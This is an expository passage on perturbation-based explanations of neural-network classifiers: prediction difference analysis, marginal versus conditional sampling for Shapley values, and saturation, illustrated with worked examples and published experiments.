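Seo and colleagues further reduced the number of runs to 62. They divided the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 superpixels in turn, removed each superpixel once and averaged the five resulting maps. This took about 5 seconds per image with GoogLeNet. In a photograph of two dogs, erasing the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while erasing the other dog or the grass had little effect.

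They fill a removed superpixel with noise around a typical colour from the edges of the image, reasoning that the edges mostly show background. The fill doesn't depend on where the superpixel lies, and it need not match the neighbouring pixels. They also set negative scores to zero, so the map no longer shows evidence against the class. The method is closer to occlusion with a well-chosen noisy colour than to conditional sampling, so its speed is little evidence of how quickly one could compute the original scores.

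### Relevant to the class and hard to predict

Zintgraf and colleagues conclude that, with conditional sampling, a region receives a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a pixel in a clear sky can only be blue or red, and that the network gives "balloon" a probability of 0.8 if it is blue and 0.2 if it is red. The pixel is in fact blue. If half of all the pixels in the data are red, marginal sampling gives

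0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

and a weight of evidence of 2 bits. If the blue surroundings reduce the chance of red to 1 in 100, conditional sampling gives

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.794

and a weight of evidence of only 0.05 bits. The network is equally sensitive to the pixel in both calculations, and only the weights have changed. Whether the pixel deserves 2 bits or almost none depends on what question the explanation is supposed to answer.

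Zintgraf and colleagues consider the lower score an improvement, because a pixel is redundant if its neighbours predict it. They expected more sophisticated generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels even further, but to require much more computation. But lowering scores this way makes the relevance map depend on the model that fills the gaps as well as on the network it is meant to explain. A ring two pixels wide can predict a stretch of sky but not a dog's eye. A model that used the whole face could predict one eye fairly well from the other, and the eye's relevance could then fall even though the network had not changed.

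## What prediction difference analysis showed on photographs and brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of people with and without HIV and to ImageNet photographs classified by AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. Their relevance maps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

"Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions: Prediction Difference Analysis" compares marginal and conditional sampling on two photographs that GoogLeNet correctly labelled "ostrich" and "saxophone". The relevance maps made with conditional sampling kept closer to the object. On the saxophone photograph, marginal sampling gave high relevance to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. The paper reports the same tendency throughout its experiments and uses conditional sampling for the rest of them.

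Conditional sampling lowers the scores of predictable pixels by design, so the tidier map is weak evidence about which pixels GoogLeNet uses. GoogLeNet may have used the predictable pixels, or they may have scored highly under marginal sampling only because the patches pasted over them looked out of place.

### One pixel at a time

Zintgraf and colleagues tested AlexNet on a photograph of an elephant, varying the size of the removed patch from a single pixel upwards. Contrary to their expectation, removing even one pixel had a measurable effect, which was largest for the pixels the network is most sensitive to. A measurable effect may still be small, since a fall in probability from 0.9990 to 0.9989 counts as 0.14 bits on the log-odds scale.

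An approximation by Zhou and Kainz helps explain what such a map contains. For a small change, the relevance of a pixel is roughly

R ≈ g · (x − m)

where g is the gradient of the class probability at that pixel, x is the pixel's value and m is the value its neighbours predict. Pixels on the outline of an object are hard to predict, which makes the difference x − m large, and *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* reports that the highest-scoring pixels lay mostly on outlines, whereas the gradient alone picked out the object itself.

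The formula may also explain why Zintgraf and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret at this size. The difference x − m is positive for a pixel brighter than predicted from its neighbours and negative for a darker one, so in wrinkled skin it can change sign from one pixel to the next. Zhou and Kainz tried the approximation in place of the full method because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. It found some of the important features, but the maps were too noisy to interpret.

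### One balloon, three networks

The same photograph can produce different maps for different networks. For a picture of a hot-air balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky, which Zintgraf and colleagues attributed to its simpler architecture. For VGG, the basket mattered far more than anything else. The second most likely class was "parachute", and they suggest that VGG had learned to distinguish the two by detecting a square basket instead of a person.

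This explanation is plausible, but it concerns only one photograph. Replacing the basket with a person and checking whether "parachute" then scores higher than "balloon" would test it directly, but *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* does not report such a test. In the same paper, the head of a penguin is evidence for the correct class in VGG and against it in AlexNet.

Prediction difference analysis also produced maps for units inside GoogLeNet. In the first layer, the maps for a photograph of a tabby cat showed where simple filters such as edge detectors responded. One feature map in the middle of the network responded mostly to animals' eyes across several photographs, and another mostly to the background. In the last convolutional layer, few feature maps responded to the cat, which suggests the units there are highly specialised.

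### What a negative score means

In a photograph that GoogLeNet labelled "cockatoo", the bird's facial features were the strongest evidence for the label, while parts of its body counted against it. The runner-up class was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues think the network most likely treated those parts as evidence for the wolf. They did not publish a "white wolf" map of the photograph, which would have been the obvious way to check this.

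Their explanation depends on the softmax, which makes the classes compete. Suppose a photograph has three possible classes, A, B and C. One region of it raises the logit of B and has no effect on the logits of A and C. Writing z for the logit, the numbers might be:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(z) with the region | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability with the region | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| exp(z) without the region | 6 | 1 | 1 |
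| Probability without the region | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Relevance in logits | 0 | +1.10 | 0 |
| Relevance in probability | −0.15 | +0.175 | −0.025 |
| Weight of evidence in bits | −1.00 | +1.58 | −0.36 |

The region contains nothing that lowers the logit of A. It has a weight of evidence of −1 bit for A only because it supports B. The log-odds of a class c show how this happens:

log odds(c) = z_c − log Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j other than c

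The first term is the class's own logit, and the second combines the logits of the other classes. For class A, removing the region doesn't change the first term but halves the sum over the other classes from 4 to 2, which doubles the odds of A. A region can therefore count against a class by lowering its logit or by raising another class's, and the weight of evidence doesn't show which, because it combines both effects in one number. The change in probability has the same ambiguity, and it always has the same sign as the change in log-odds because the two quantities rise and fall together.

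Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps for logits with maps for probabilities, using AlexNet and a photograph whose three most likely classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit maps looked alike, since the same features identify any elephant. Logit maps for different breeds of dog were also similar. The three probability maps for the elephant photograph looked quite different, and the ears were the deciding feature between the classes.

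Logit maps can also mislead, because a region that raises every logit equally has positive relevance for every class but does not change the probabilities or the decision. To find out why the network chose one elephant class over another, one could instead map the difference between their logits. In the example, the region's relevance for z_A − z_B is −1.10, which does not depend on any third class.

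The replacement can also produce a negative score. If the sampled patches look more like a cockatoo than the real feathers do, replacing the feathers raises the probability of "cockatoo", so the feathers appear to be evidence against that class.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, doubt the method's negative scores for a related reason. In their examples, the regions that counted most against a class were parts of the object itself, whereas LIME and their own variant picked out distracting surroundings. They argue that the edited images are out-of-distribution, so the measured effect is unreliable. That is a fair worry, but negative scores on the object aren't necessarily wrong, since GoogLeNet may really treat a cockatoo's body as evidence for a wolf.

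Zhou and Kainz provide more direct evidence that the sign can depend on the replacement. They explained VGG's predictions for five photographs with the original method and with their faster version, which uses the average replacement. In both versions, a husky's ears and nose counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and its forehead as evidence against. But the husky's chest counted against the class only in the original version, and the feathers on a bee-eater's back had opposite signs in the two maps.

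Another method, from *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, searches directly for negative evidence, meaning pixels that improve the result for the target class when altered. That improvement doesn't show whether the original pixels supported a rival class.

### Judging the maps by eye

Zintgraf and colleagues chose most of their photographs from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and they describe them as quite representative. Their appendix adds 34 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, each with a gradient map for comparison. These maps explain the correct class even where the network predicted a different one. One map of a scuba diver shows evidence against "scuba diver", which Zintgraf and colleagues attribute to the diver looking more like a teapot to the classifier.

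Using random photographs guards against the selection of favorable examples, but readers still have to judge the maps by eye. The paper does not test faithfulness, for example with a deletion test. Gu and Tresp later ran a simple test of this kind on 1,000 photographs, and prediction difference analysis did worse than their own variant of it.

For a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, which VGG correctly labelled "maillot", the original prediction difference analysis gave the highest relevance to a large area of wall beside her. Zhou and Kainz thought it unlikely that the wall helped the classifier. Their faster version, which fills each patch with the exact mean, did not highlight the wall, but it did when they used the average of 10 samples instead. They conclude that the sampling mainly determines which regions the original method highlights.

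Random error alone doesn't fully explain this, since averaging over overlapping patches should cancel much of it. The samples may also be rougher than a plain wall. If the added texture lowers the probability of "maillot", it will do so in every patch, so averaging won't remove the effect. An average of 10 samples keeps about a third of the roughness of a single sample, which would fit the return of the wall.

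Zhou and Kainz also checked whether their faster version gives consistent results. They rotated, flipped and cropped the husky photograph, and the ears and nose remained strong evidence in all but one of the altered versions. In that one, one ear was no longer visible and the eye became evidence for the class instead. An eye was also the strongest evidence in a second photograph, of a husky with one ear hidden. This suggests that the maps reflect something stable in VGG, at least for huskies.

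### Brain scans of people with HIV

For the medical experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues used scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people in Amsterdam. Each point in a scan, called a voxel, held a value for fractional anisotropy, which tends to be lower where the microscopic structure of brain tissue is damaged. They used 12 slices of each scan, which contained about 119,000 of its 902,629 voxels.

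The classifier was a logistic regression rather than a deep network. It multiplies each voxel value by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. It was trained on the 70 healthy people and the first 70 patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, it classified 69.3 per cent of the scans correctly. That is about 97 of the 140, compared with the 70 expected from guessing.

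On the brain scans, prediction difference analysis removed cubes of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels and sampled the replacements from the surrounding 7 by 7 by 7 cube. This took about half an hour per scan on an ordinary processor. The resulting maps looked considerably less noisy than a plot of the classifier's regression weights, a common way to present such classifiers in neuroscience. The weights are also the same for every patient, so they can't explain an individual diagnosis.

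Because the model is so simple, one can work out what the method adds to the weights. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the voxels, so the relevance of a cube is approximately

R = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

with the sum running over its 27 voxels, where mᵢ is the value that the surrounding voxels predict. This is the formula for occlusion of a linear model, with a prediction from the neighbours in place of the fixed baseline. It is only approximate because the method averages probabilities before taking the log-odds.

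Suppose a voxel has a weight of −2 for "HIV", a value of 0.4 and neighbours that predict 0.5. Its relevance is −2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = +0.2, or 0.29 bits in favour of HIV. If damage has lowered the whole neighbourhood to 0.4, the neighbours also predict about 0.4, and the voxel's relevance is close to zero. The classifier adds the same −2 × 0.4 to its sum in both cases. The method can therefore show a small spot of damage clearly but almost miss damage spread over a wide area, which a doctor would need to know before using the maps.

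The maps also look smoother partly because each voxel's score is an average over up to 27 overlapping cubes. The scattered weights describe this classifier exactly, however noisy they look. With 119,000 weights and only 140 scans, some of the scatter may well be noise that the classifier learned.

Zintgraf and colleagues showed maps for four healthy people and four patients, all correctly classified, and found distinct patterns in the two groups. They showed none of the roughly three in ten scans the classifier got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful to a doctor. They did no thorough analysis with medical experts and wrote, "we claim no medical validity".

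They also assume that a better classifier's explanations come closer to the true difference between the classes. This can fail when a classifier succeeds by using an irrelevant cue, as the wolf classifier did with snow. In medical data, a difference between scanners could be such a cue. That is less likely here because each scanner was used on an even mix of patients and healthy people, although the numbers of people given for each scanner add up to 160, not 170.

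### Superpixels and several scales

Square patches don't follow object boundaries, so they often contain part of the object and part of the background. Wei, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, instead removed one or more superpixels at a time. Superpixels tend to follow visible edges, which makes the maps easier to read, but they are derived from the image, not from the network. If a network relies on a small part of a large, uniform superpixel, the whole superpixel receives the score.

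The multi-scale method of Seo and colleagues reduces this problem by combining maps from coarse and fine divisions of the image. In a photograph of a violin, a coarse division showed the overall shape and a fine one showed the details. A smaller Samoyed showed up well only when they divided the image into at least 8 superpixels. Their combined maps also marked the drink as relevant to "eggnog" and the container as relevant to "coffee mug". They found it unclear whether the original method made this distinction.

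They then compared their maps with the outlines of objects in 100 photographs. Overall, their method matched the outlines better than five alternatives, including the original prediction difference analysis. But a good match with the outline does not show that a map is faithful to the network's decision. The choice of photographs probably also helped. Each showed a single object on a white background. The method takes its fill colour from the edges of the image, so the fill was white too and could replace an object without leaving an obvious patch.

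In a follow-up, Seo, Oh and colleagues also ran the network with only one superpixel visible, which measures whether that superpixel is enough to support the class. They combined the result with the effect of hiding the superpixel, which measures whether the rest of the image is enough without it. This improved the overlap between the maps and the objects by 3.3 per cent.

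## Two correlated features: why "removal" has more than one meaning

Zintgraf and colleagues considered a low score for a predictable pixel an improvement. Other researchers reject conditional sampling altogether. A model with two features can show what they disagree about, and it is small enough to work out every number by hand.

The features x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they match in 95 per cent of cases. The model outputs 0.9 if x₁ = 1 and 0.1 if x₁ = 0, and it ignores x₂. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 0.9, or 3.17 bits in log-odds.

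To measure the relevance of x₁, keep x₂ = 1 and replace x₁:

| Replacement for x₁ | Average output | Log-odds of the average | Relevance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 0 | 0.10 | −3.17 bits | 6.34 bits |
| Baseline 1 | 0.90 | 3.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Marginal sampling (1 in half of the draws) | 0.50 | 0 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Conditional sampling (1 in 95 per cent of the draws) | 0.86 | 2.62 bits | 0.55 bits |

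The 0.86 in the last row is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1. The relevance of x₂ is zero under every rule, because x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ changes.

Now let x₂ be a perfect copy of x₁. Conditional sampling then always restores the removed 1, so the relevance of x₁ falls to zero. Both features then have zero relevance, although the output depends entirely on x₁.

Shapley values avoid this blank result because they average over every order of adding the features. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.5. When one feature is a perfect copy of the other and sampling is conditional, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore contributes 0.4 in one order and 0 in the other, so both receive an average of 0.2, even though the model ignores x₂.

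| Shapley values, in probability | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling, 95 per cent accuracy | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Conditional sampling, perfect copy | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) point out in *PredDiff* that, under conditional sampling, the score from prediction difference analysis is the term in the Shapley average in which all the other features are already present. In that term, a copy of the feature has already supplied its information.

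### Intervening on the model's input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal sampling is the right way to drop a feature. They distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number entered into the model to represent it. The properties that x₁ and x₂ represent may have a common cause, but anyone can change one number without changing the other, and only these numbers cause the model's output.

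Suppose that only x₂ = 1 is known. Observing this value makes it likely that x₁ is also 1. But setting x₂ to 1 by hand gives no information about x₁, just as pushing up a barometer's needle gives no information about the weather. On this view, removal is about setting inputs, so x₁ still equals 1 with probability 0.5. The average output is 0.5 whether or not x₂ is set, so x₂ gets no credit.

Their target was SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. Its developers, Lundberg and Lee, had defined missing features by conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was correct and that attempts to improve it with better conditional estimates were misguided. They show this with a two-feature case much like the one above, in which the model returns x₁, and x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁.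 When both features are 1, the unused x₂ gets a conditional Shapley value of 0.25.

Their numerical tests add less support. They used linear models and defined the correct relevance of a feature as its weight times its distance from its mean. Marginal Shapley values equal exactly this quantity for a linear model, so marginal sampling was almost bound to come closer to it, as it did on both simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors.

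Explanations based on marginal sampling also depend on the data. If x₁ were 1 in 90 per cent of cases instead of half, the average output would be 0.82 and the relevance of x₁ would fall from 3.17 to 0.98 bits, with no change to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, object to a similar effect. Their model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. For the input (2, 2), a feature that is 2 in 90 per cent of the data gets 0.1, while one that is 2 in half of the data gets 0.5, although they play the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, because the explanation concerns how far the output departs from its average, and an unusual value contributes more to that departure. This seems right, but it means that the score describes a comparison with a population.

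### One name for many calculations

Researchers often justify Shapley values with a theorem showing that they are the only scores with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi list nine approaches that apply Shapley's idea, or an extension of it, to models and give very different results. The theorem applies once someone has specified the model's output for every subset of known features, but it doesn't determine how to fill in the unknown ones.

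One of the properties, called Dummy, requires that a feature the model never uses get zero credit. Conditional Shapley values violate it, as the 0.2 for x₂ shows. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, yet the other seven also received credit. They warn that in a fairness check, this could lead people to conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it does not use.

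Sundararajan and Najmi also show that conditional sampling can fail for lack of data. The obvious way to estimate the conditional average is to average over the training examples that match the known features. If a feature's values have many decimal places, the only match may be the input itself. For example, if we add a little noise to x₁ and x₂ so that no value occurs twice, either feature alone matches only the original input. The conditional average is then 0.9, and each feature receives 0.2, even if the two were originally independent. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to decide that.

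Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with values from one chosen reference input, the baseline. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies a stricter list of properties, including Dummy. In the example, a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0.8, and a baseline of (1, 1) gives it zero, so the method is unique only for a given baseline. They present this choice as useful because an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age to exclude age from the reasons. When no baseline is an obvious choice, they suggest averaging over random ones, which amounts to marginal sampling.

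Even marginal sampling has two versions, since the missing values can be drawn together from one training example or separately. Suppose a model multiplies two identical features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Drawing both values from the same example gives 1 × 1 or 0 × 0, for an average of 0.5. Drawing them separately can also give 1 × 0 or 0 × 1, which lowers the average to 0.25.

### Keeping to inputs that can occur

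The case for conditional sampling starts from those impossible combinations. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that marginal sampling evaluates a model on inputs it was not trained on. The "data manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

This seems harmless in the two-feature example because the model is defined everywhere and ignores x₂ even on the input (0, 1). A trained network might not ignore x₂ there. If x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁, the input (0, 1) never appears in training, and the network could output anything for it, for example 0.99. Marginal sampling would then average 0.9 and 0.99 and give x₁ a relevance of −0.93 bits, counting it as evidence against the class because of an input that never occurs.

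Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal sampling can hide a model's dependence on a feature. When x₂ is a perfect copy of x₁, a second model that uses x₂ instead of x₁ makes the same decisions as the first on all real data. Marginal sampling gives all the credit to x₁ for the first model and to x₂ for the second, while conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.2 for both models. If x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is a perfect stand-in for it, someone could remove sex from the marginal explanation by switching to the second model, without changing any decisions.

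They tried something close to this on 1994 census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The altered network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5 per cent of cases. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value of sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

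Sundararajan and Najmi worried about the same kind of case but reached the opposite verdict. Credit for an unused feature is misleading if we want to know whether the model reads a person's sex, but useful if we want to know whether its decisions follow sex by some other route. We can't tell from a conditional score alone which of these is happening. The scores of 0.2 and 0.2 fit a model that reads x₁, one that reads x₂ and one that reads both, and these models would give quite different results for a person whose features didn't match.

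Their clearest test of outliers used 10,000 generated examples with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the examples, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every example correctly. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features received the five highest scores. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling produced far fewer errors. Marginal sampling did worse because it can combine half of an example full of zeros with half of an example full of ones, which creates a new outlier.

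The result is convincing for this task, where the aim is to detect a broken relation between features. However, the correct answer was defined by how the data were generated, not by how the detector works. In the linear tests of Janzing and colleagues, it was defined by the model's weights, and both evaluations used a standard that already favoured the method being tested.

Covert and colleagues' more general reason for supporting conditional sampling is that no other rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. Someone who knows that x₂ = 1 but not the value of x₁ should expect an output of 0.86. Expecting 0.5 would mean ignoring the information that x₂ gives about x₁.

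### A question about the model or about the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither sampling rule is right in general. Marginal sampling, which they call interventional, is true to the model, while conditional sampling, which they call observational, is true to the data. Their paper is partly a response to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which argues that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose and counts the existence of two rules as part of the problem.

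They argue for marginal sampling with the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in rank order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. They more or less acknowledge that this had to happen, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the score by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The marginal ranking still gives the applicant sound advice. In the two-feature example, an applicant who changes x₂ gains nothing, however much credit x₂ received.

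Their example for conditional sampling is a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40, because genes with zero weight also got credit if they were correlated with genes the model used. In the two-feature example, a biologist would likewise want to test x₂ as well as x₁, since the data barely distinguish them.

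Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, worked about as well. With marginal sampling, the Elastic Net recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso did. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional estimates took six hours. When the question is about the world, it may therefore be easier to change the model than the explanation method.

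A conditional score can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 people, using a model with four features that did not include body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, it received credit and the scores of the other features fell. The explanation therefore depended on which unused features they included, even though the model stayed the same.

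The distinction between model and data resolves much of the dispute, but not all of it. Explaining the census network is a question about a model, yet someone checking it for bias would want the score that is "true to the data". If a network behaves erratically on impossible inputs, a score that is true to the model on those inputs may be useless. Chen and colleagues consider marginal sampling the best choice for most explanations of models. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both that group's paper and *Explaining by Removing*, which defends conditional sampling, so the disagreement is not simply between research groups.

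### A patch of open sky

Pixels depend on one another far more than columns in a table do. Suppose a network uses the blue of the sky in a photograph as evidence for "balloon", and we remove one patch of sky far from the balloon.

With marginal sampling, the patch might become a rectangle of leaves. If the score for "balloon" falls, changing these inputs did cause the fall, as Janzing and colleagues argue, but the leaves may have contributed as much as the loss of blue. In photographs, nearly every combination of patch and surroundings is unusual, whereas two binary features that normally match have only two unusual combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

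If we remove one patch of sky, conditional sampling fills the gap with more sky, and the output barely changes. The same happens for every patch, so the whole sky can appear irrelevant even if the network depends on it completely, just as a feature with a perfect copy can. Conditional Shapley values would give the sky credit, because a single patch added early makes it likely that the surrounding patches are sky too. But they would also credit patches the network doesn't use. If it used only the top left corner, the rest of the sky would share the credit because it is also blue.

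The data problem that Sundararajan and Najmi describe is also worst for images. Almost no other photograph contains exactly the same patch, so exact matching would leave only the original and give every patch an equal score. Conditional sampling for images always relies on a second model to supply the missing pixels.

Frye and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the conditional average. The first uses a generative model to produce plausible values for the missing features. The second trains a separate network to predict the original model's average output directly from the features that remain. This network must be retrained for each model being explained, but it needed about a tenth as many runs of that model. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error in predicting the original model's output from partial images was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for the generative model and 0.045 for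 marginal sampling. Because the conditional average minimises this error, the figures show how well each method estimates that average, but they don't show whether it is the right quantity to estimate.

The conditional maps of the digits were more concentrated and showed the pen strokes clearly, whereas the marginal maps were faint and scattered. With marginal sampling, the network made sensible predictions only when most of the original pixels remained, which is good evidence that it handled the mixed images poorly. The visible strokes are weaker evidence, since a simple edge detector can also trace a digit.

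Chen and colleagues note that the conflict disappears when the features are independent, because marginal and conditional sampling are then the same. They suggest describing the input by its underlying independent factors. For the balloon, one could change the colour of the whole sky at once, which keeps the photograph plausible and still tests whether the network uses the blue. Nobody has a general method for finding such factors in photographs, but choosing larger, more meaningful regions gets closer to them.

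### The dispute in 2026

The choice between the conditional and marginal definitions remains unsettled. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional definition standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software sample from the marginal distribution by default. Both can be true because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution but computed it with the marginal one. Someone who runs the software and cites the definition may therefore describe a calculation that the software did not perform.

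Later papers have adopted the vocabulary of Chen and colleagues. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) calls the tension between model and data well known, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both kinds of Shapley value when checking models for unequal treatment.

Some newer work criticizes both rules and takes into account which features cause which. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) argues that marginal sampling misses a feature's indirect effect through another feature, and that conditional sampling lets an effect change the estimate of its cause. *RelShap* (2026) lets one feature determine another without allowing the reverse inference. In its linear example, half of the determined feature's contribution moves to the feature that determines it. Applied to the perfect copy, this gives x₁ the full 0.4 if x₁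 determines x₂, and gives each feature 0.2 if x₂ determines x₁. This is attractive for tabular data whose causal structure is known. However, Janzing and colleagues deliberately avoided needing such knowledge, and neighbouring pixels rarely cause one another.

*MinShap* (2026) identifies a problem with the averaging itself. A feature that adds nothing once all the others are known can still get a positive Shapley value, as x₂ does under conditional sampling, so the score is a poor guide to which features one could drop.

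People's preferences have not settled the matter either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version that draws each missing feature separately as the clearest, although it produces the most unrealistic inputs. Clarity does not establish faithfulness, and unrealistic inputs can also undermine tests of faithfulness. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) finds that models altered only on unrealistic inputs, to mislead SHAP and LIME, can also mislead measures of explanation quality.

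## When no single removal changes the output: the zebra test

Marginal and conditional sampling often disagree about how much a removed feature matters. They agree when the rest of the input is enough for the decision on its own, because the score is then close to zero whatever fills the gap. Gu and Tresp demonstrated this with a photograph of two zebras. They removed a zebra's head in one copy and part of a body in two others, then ran five standard networks on all four pictures. The probabilities of "zebra" were:

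| Network | Original | Head removed | Part of a body removed | Another part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

Every probability changed by less than 0.01, and filling the gaps with random noise led to the same conclusion. For DenseNet, the head's relevance is +0.0094, while the relevance of the two parts of the body is −0.0095 and −0.0068. A relevance map would therefore show parts of a zebra's body as weak evidence against "zebra".

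Gu and Tresp call this saturation. Several features are each enough to produce the output, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Saturation can also shift relevance to the background. In another photograph, prediction difference analysis marked the grass around a tiger as relevant to "tiger". Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger hardly changed the output because the rest was still visible, so the small drop from removing some grass stood out.

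### High probabilities hide some of the change

Gu and Tresp subtracted probabilities, which compresses differences near 1, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues had used log-odds. Removing the head lowers VGG's zebra probability from 0.9999 to 0.9995, so the probability of "not a zebra" rises fivefold. This gives the head a weight of evidence of about 2.3 bits, although rounding makes the figure approximate. Rounding could also hide changes in AlexNet and Inception. A rise from 0.99990 to 0.99994 is a change of 0.7 bits, but the table would show both as 0.9999.

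To check whether the softmax was responsible, Gu and Tresp repeated the analysis with the logit for "zebra". This did not always help, and they report that saturation remained in Inception and ResNet. They also note that users of a closed model may not have access to its logits, though anyone who has the probability can compute the log-odds.

Blücher and colleagues recommend calibrating the network instead, so that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. They do this by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, and describe it as the natural way to deal with saturation. It should help when probabilities are very close to 1. But if removing the zebra's head leaves the logits unchanged, dividing them will not create a difference. A well-calibrated network may also be right to keep the probability of "zebra" at 99 per cent when the head is missing.

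So the table mixes two effects, a ceiling on the probability and real redundancy in the photograph. Gu and Tresp consider saturation widespread in current networks. One picture of two zebras can't establish that, though saturation is plausible for any large object with a repeating texture.

### Two ones and a zero

Real redundancy is easier to study in a model with three features, each 0 or 1, whose output is the largest of the three. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is

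max(1, 1, 0) = 1

Replacing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect because the other is still 1. Replacing x₃ has no effect either, since the output can't exceed 1. All three features therefore have zero relevance under every replacement rule, even though the output would be 0 if x₁ and x₂ were both 0.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) imagined asking someone who knows Boolean logic for the result of "1 OR 1". If we hide either value, the person still answers 1, so each value seems irrelevant. They called methods that hide one value at a time "myopic", and their criticism included the 2008 method that Kononenko himself had developed with Robnik-Šikonja. Seven years after this criticism, Zintgraf and colleagues built prediction difference analysis on that 2008 method and applied it to deep networks.

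### Keeping one feature instead of removing one

Gu and Tresp propose contextual prediction difference analysis, which keeps a single feature and removes all the others. The resulting loss is

Lᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ alone)

The n − 1 removed features share this loss equally, and the relevance of a feature is the sum of its shares:

rᵢ = Σ Lⱼ / (n − 1), summed over all j ≠ i

For max(1, 1, 0), with absent features set to 0, the calculation is short:

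1. Keep only x₁. The output is still 1, so there is no loss to share.
2. Keep only x₂. Again there is no loss.
3. Keep only x₃. The output falls to 0, and x₁ and x₂ each receive half of the loss of 1.

The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as desired. But they depend on setting absent features to 0, and the general formula in the same paper instead averages over the values an absent feature could take. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, keeping only x₃ gives an average output of 0.75, because at least one of the other two features is 1 in three of the four cases. The loss is then 0.25, and the scores are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.

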